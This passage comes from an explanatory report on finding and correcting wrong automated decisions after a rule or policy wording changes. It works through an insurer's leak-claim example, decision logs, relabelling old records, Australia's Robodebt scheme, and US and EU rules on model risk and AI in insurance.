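The insurer should search for past errors before it repairs the system, because a repair can destroy evidence. If a programmer overwrites the limit, or somebody deletes the passage that misled a language model, nobody can later prove what the system did in March. The insurer should first save a copy of the model, the settings and the document store. How many decisions it then has to review depends on what it recorded at the time. In six months the model refused 1,200 of 6,000 claims, and 300 of those refusals were on renewed policies.

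| What the insurer can search by | Files to reopen | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal date and length of leak | 180 | 60 hours |
| Renewal date only | 300 | 100 hours |
| Neither | 1,200 | 400 hours |

The search should also cover errors in the customer's favour. There are none here, because the new wording only widened the cover. If the insurer had cut the limit, it would have paid claims it didn't owe, and managers and lawyers would have to decide whether to ask for any of the money back. A customer who didn't claim for a 20-day leak because the call centre told them not to bother was also harmed, but won't appear in any list of refusals.

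After the repair, the insurer adds the 180 files to its matched cases and reruns the full set. The old tests evidently missed this error, so passing them again would be little evidence that the repair worked.

The insurer then has to decide each old case under the wording that governed it. If it reran all 1,200 refusals with a 30-day limit, it would correct 180 decisions and wrongly pay 540 claims on policies that had not yet renewed. The insurer should write to every affected customer, without waiting for complaints, to explain the mistake, state the new decision and the amount due, and tell them how to dispute it. If it paid only those who asked, and 12% did, about 22 of the 180 would get their money.

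### What a decision log must hold

A decision log is a record that the system writes each time it decides a case. To carry out the six steps, a firm needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Case number and date of decision | Finding the customer's file |
| Facts as the system received them | Rerunning the case, since staff may correct the live record later |
| Date that selects the rule | Working out which version governed |
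| Rule and version applied, or passages retrieved | Finding every case decided under the wrong one |
| Version of the model, instructions, filters and settings | Rebuilding the system as it was |
| Output, with any score and the conditions that decided it | Separating a wrong rule from a misapplied one |
| Final decision, and who made or changed it | Finding cases in which a person overrode the system |
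| What the firm told the customer | Correcting it |
| Later appeals, corrections and payments | Avoiding a second payment or a second letter |

The firm should also log the cases that a filter sends elsewhere or drops, because those never reach the system that makes the decision. Staff can test the log by picking ten decisions from last year and trying to reproduce the outputs from the log alone. If they can't, they won't be able to do it for thousands of decisions under pressure.

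A log like this holds a lot of personal data, so the firm has to restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it. That date should fall after the deadline for customers to challenge a decision, so that the firm still has the evidence when the last appeals arrive.

### Changing a rule, a document or a model

| Repair | When it takes effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule in a rules engine | At once, for every case the edit covers | The edit also covers cases that the old rule still governs |
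| Add or relabel text in a document store | At the next search | The search returns the wrong edition, or the model relies on its training |
| Retrain a model | After collecting data, training and validation | The model blends two rules, learns its own errors, or changes decisions that were right |

An auditor can read an edited rule and see which passage a search returned. Retraining changes many or all of a model's parameters, so the firm has to retest it on everything, including products the amendment did not affect.

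Blending happens when the training data include claims decided under both rules but not the date the new rule took effect. If the leak insurer retrained on the whole year's claims, half of the 20-day leaks would be labeled as covered, so the model would give every such leak a score of about 0.5. Whether it paid or refused them would then depend on chance variation in the data.

Uncorrected decisions can also carry the old model's errors into a new one. If the insurer trains on the old model's decisions, the data will contain refusals for 20-day leaks under both wordings. Suppose 12% of the wrongly refused customers appealed and won. Only 12% of these leaks on renewed policies would then be labeled as covered, and the new model would keep refusing them, even with the start date as an input. The insurer has to correct the labels before training the new model.

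### Relabelling old records after a definition changes

In August 2026, Lamaakal tested a method of correcting labels for models whose correct answers are set by a written rule, such as a bank's definition of a suspicious payment. Software compares the old and new definitions and lists the conditions that changed. It sets aside every stored record whose answer cannot have changed, applies the new definition to the rest, and trains the existing model further on the relabelled records. It mixes in some unaffected records so that the model still handles the unaffected cases correctly.

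Suppose a claim is payable only if the policy was in force and the leak lasted no longer than the limit. If the policy had lapsed, raising the limit can't change the answer, so the software can set the claim aside. To do this, it needs a stored record of which conditions decided each case. When Lamaakal removed that record, the software had to reprocess everything.

The tests used four public datasets, covering simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and citations between papers. Lamaakal wrote the rules and their revisions. The results below are averages over five kinds of revision:

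| Method | Accuracy | Stored records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Retrain on the most recent 20% of records | 88.5% | 20.0% | 389 s |
| Relabel and train on a random sample | 88.8% | 14.7% | 210 s |
| Relabel and train on the records a change could affect | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain from scratch | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

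Retraining on recent records, which many firms would do by habit, recovered little more than half of the lost accuracy. Relabelling everything did best and still took under 17 minutes, so an insurer with a few thousand claims and a rule that software can execute may as well relabel them all. Selecting which cases to relabel is more useful when a person has to read each file. With only 32 human labels, choosing uncertain cases from the data that the revision affected gave a macro-F1 score (which weights each possible answer equally) of 89.2 out of 100, compared with 83.5 for choosing at random.

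Lamaakal also reports that the selective method recovered 94.6% of the affected records, while a random sample of the same size, 14.7% of all records, recovered 71.1%. This is hard to interpret, because a random 14.7% of the records should contain only about 14.7% of the affected ones, so the measure can't be a plain count. However recovery was measured, a firm looking for customers to compensate should run an exact search of all its files, because a shortfall that barely changes a model's accuracy would still leave some customers unpaid.

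In these tests, the new definition also replaced the old one for every record, whereas an insurer's older policies keep their older wording. The insurer can train the system on both wordings by entering each past claim twice, once with each version and the answer it gives. A year's 12,000 claims would become 24,000 examples, including 1,440 pairs in which only the version and the answer differ. The invented answers are for training only and must stay out of customers' files.

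### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Australian law based the main working-age benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. The government had fortnightly figures from the recipients and annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit. The arithmetic was correct, but the result matched a person's real fortnightly income only if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

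In a hypothetical example, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in each. The software averages the student's annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only A$100, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, and the student receives a demand for A$5,200 that they don't owe.

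The scheme ran automatically on rules that people had written, not on a learned model. Its assumption of steady income was false for many recipients from the start, so this was a context mismatch without drift. Automation greatly increased the number of demands and removed much of the staff checking that might have stopped them.

The Royal Commission found that in 2014, before the scheme began, departmental lawyers had questioned whether averaging was legal. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against debts calculated this way. The government kept averaging until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It took more than two years after the 2017 rulings to complete the first step of the response procedure.

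The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

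The government couldn't have corrected these debts by rerunning the software, because annual tax figures don't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. It promised refunds for any debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Any firm that hasn't kept the facts its governing rule requires may face the same choice between cancelling a decision and asking customers for old paperwork.

### US guidance for banks

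In April 2026, three US banking agencies issued guidance on models, known as SR 26-2. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used to combat money laundering, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies warn that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. They advise banks to test models on later data, keep an inventory of them, and have them challenged by independent experts with enough standing to force changes.

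The Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks to monitor whether a model still performs as expected given changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". The list doesn't include changes in the law, so a bank that followed it word for word could watch its customers closely and still miss an amendment to an ownership threshold.

The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and most rules engines, so it also leaves out many of the systems that could apply such a threshold. If a bank used the same outdated threshold in a rules engine, a language-model assistant and a scoring model, only the scoring model would clearly be covered.

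Banks also don't have to follow it. The agencies expect it to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But in a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Other laws apply whatever technology a bank uses. The penalties against TD and Bank of America, for example, came under anti-money-laundering law, which applies whether or not the monitoring software counts as a model.

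More guidance may follow. The OCC says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and its partners plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### What US insurance regulators ask

*Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025) reports that state insurance regulators, acting through the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and that 24 states had adopted it by October 2025. The bulletin, which explains how regulators expect insurers to comply with existing law, calls for a written programme to govern AI. Regulators who use it may ask insurers for evidence that they test their models for drift. When Hilton wrote, regulators were divided over whether to go further and draft a model law.

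The NAIC's definition of model drift is broad enough to include rule shift. According to the meeting papers in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), it covers changes in "definitions" as well as changes in distributions and statistical properties. On that reading, an insurer that tests only for changes in its mix of claims is testing for only part of what the regulators mean by drift.

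To check how insurers carry out such programmes, the regulators wrote four questionnaires, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. They cover the number of AI systems an insurer uses, its governance, its high-risk models, and the data behind them. For each high-risk model, the August 2026 draft asks for the version number, the limits on its use, the date of the last test, and how the insurer tests for drift before and after release. The limits on use correspond to part of a scope record. The draft doesn't ask which version of a rule or policy wording the model applies, so an insurer could answer every question without revealing that a model still uses last year's version.

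The pilot began in March 2026, and its twelve participating states used the questionnaires in examinations of how insurers treat customers, in financial examinations and in general inquiries, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The pilot led to changes in the draft. Regulators now ask outright for an inventory of models, count generative AI separately from older statistical models, and ask how the insurer oversees vendors' models, according to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. The timetable called for two more rounds of public comment and a vote on a final version in November.

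A completed questionnaire shows what an insurer says it does. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August to look for monitoring that leads to action, such as a changed threshold or a new human review. He considered a dashboard that never leads to a change weak evidence. He also said that insurers mostly describe their AI governance to him in conversation, usually saying that a human is in the loop, and that he had seen little of it in writing. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, so this is one analyst's impression.

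### Objections to the pilot, and the replies

Trade associations opposed much of the plan. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) raised the most detailed objections in a letter to the regulators, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). The regulators answered many of these objections at a meeting in December 2025, according to the NAIC's minutes, and in later drafts.

| Objection | Regulators' answer |
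|---|---|
| Leave out software that makes no decisions by itself | Kept in, because such software influences the people who decide |
| Ask only about direct effects on customers | The August draft counts models with a direct effect on customers, but also those with a material financial effect |
| Write a separate questionnaire for financial examinations | One set for now, partly because regulators lack staff. They may split it later |
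| Accept any answer that the insurer gave another state in the past 12 months | Examiners may accept an earlier answer if it is "still current and applicable" |
| Strengthen confidentiality | Each state's own law applies, and examiners should cite it when they ask |
| Drop the questionnaire on data | Kept in the August draft |

The dispute over earlier answers matters because distribution shift can make those answers outdated. If the leak insurer had described its claims model in November, the description would have been accurate, and the 12-month rule would have required regulators to accept it the following June. By then the model would have been wrong on 6% of claims. The insurers' worry about repeated requests is also reasonable. A short statement of what has changed since the last answer could address both concerns.

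ACLI also wanted a more fully developed tool before any pilot began. Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, replied that a broad pilot would provide the information needed to narrow the questions later, according to the NAIC's February 2026 minutes.

Another demand was that participation be voluntary, with no penalties based on the pilot's findings. The regulators added a statement that their governance questions create no new requirements. However, the NAIC's pilot plan (2026) leaves states free to take other action on AI. California, one of the twelve, was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop by mid-November, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

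### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. For insurers, these are assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is also high-risk, but detecting financial fraud is not. The list does not include car insurance, home insurance or claims handling as such, so these duties would not apply to the leak insurer's model. The Act's recitals also exclude systems that only execute rules written by people from the definition of AI. A life insurer's hand-written price table would therefore not count as AI, even if it contained the same mistake as a trained pricing model, which would be high-risk.

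For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A life insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model is both provider and deployer.

Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If they find that it no longer meets the Act's requirements, they must correct, withdraw or disable it. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules financial law already imposes on them.

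Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Errors can go unnoticed for longer than that. If the leak insurer kept its logs for only six months and discovered its mistake at the end of December, it would have lost the entries for about 180 of the 720 customers it had wrongly refused.

The main European document on insurance uses of AI outside the high-risk list is an opinion that EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new requirements. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk of each use, and its advice covers fairness, data quality, human oversight and security. It also wants insurers to keep records that would let someone reproduce a model's results, and to give customers a way to seek redress.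 A home insurer's claims model is therefore still supervised, but under general insurance law.

A firm's rule register should include the AI Act's timetable. As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing and credit scoring. Compliance staff should take the start date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because many guides written before the proposal give only the original date.
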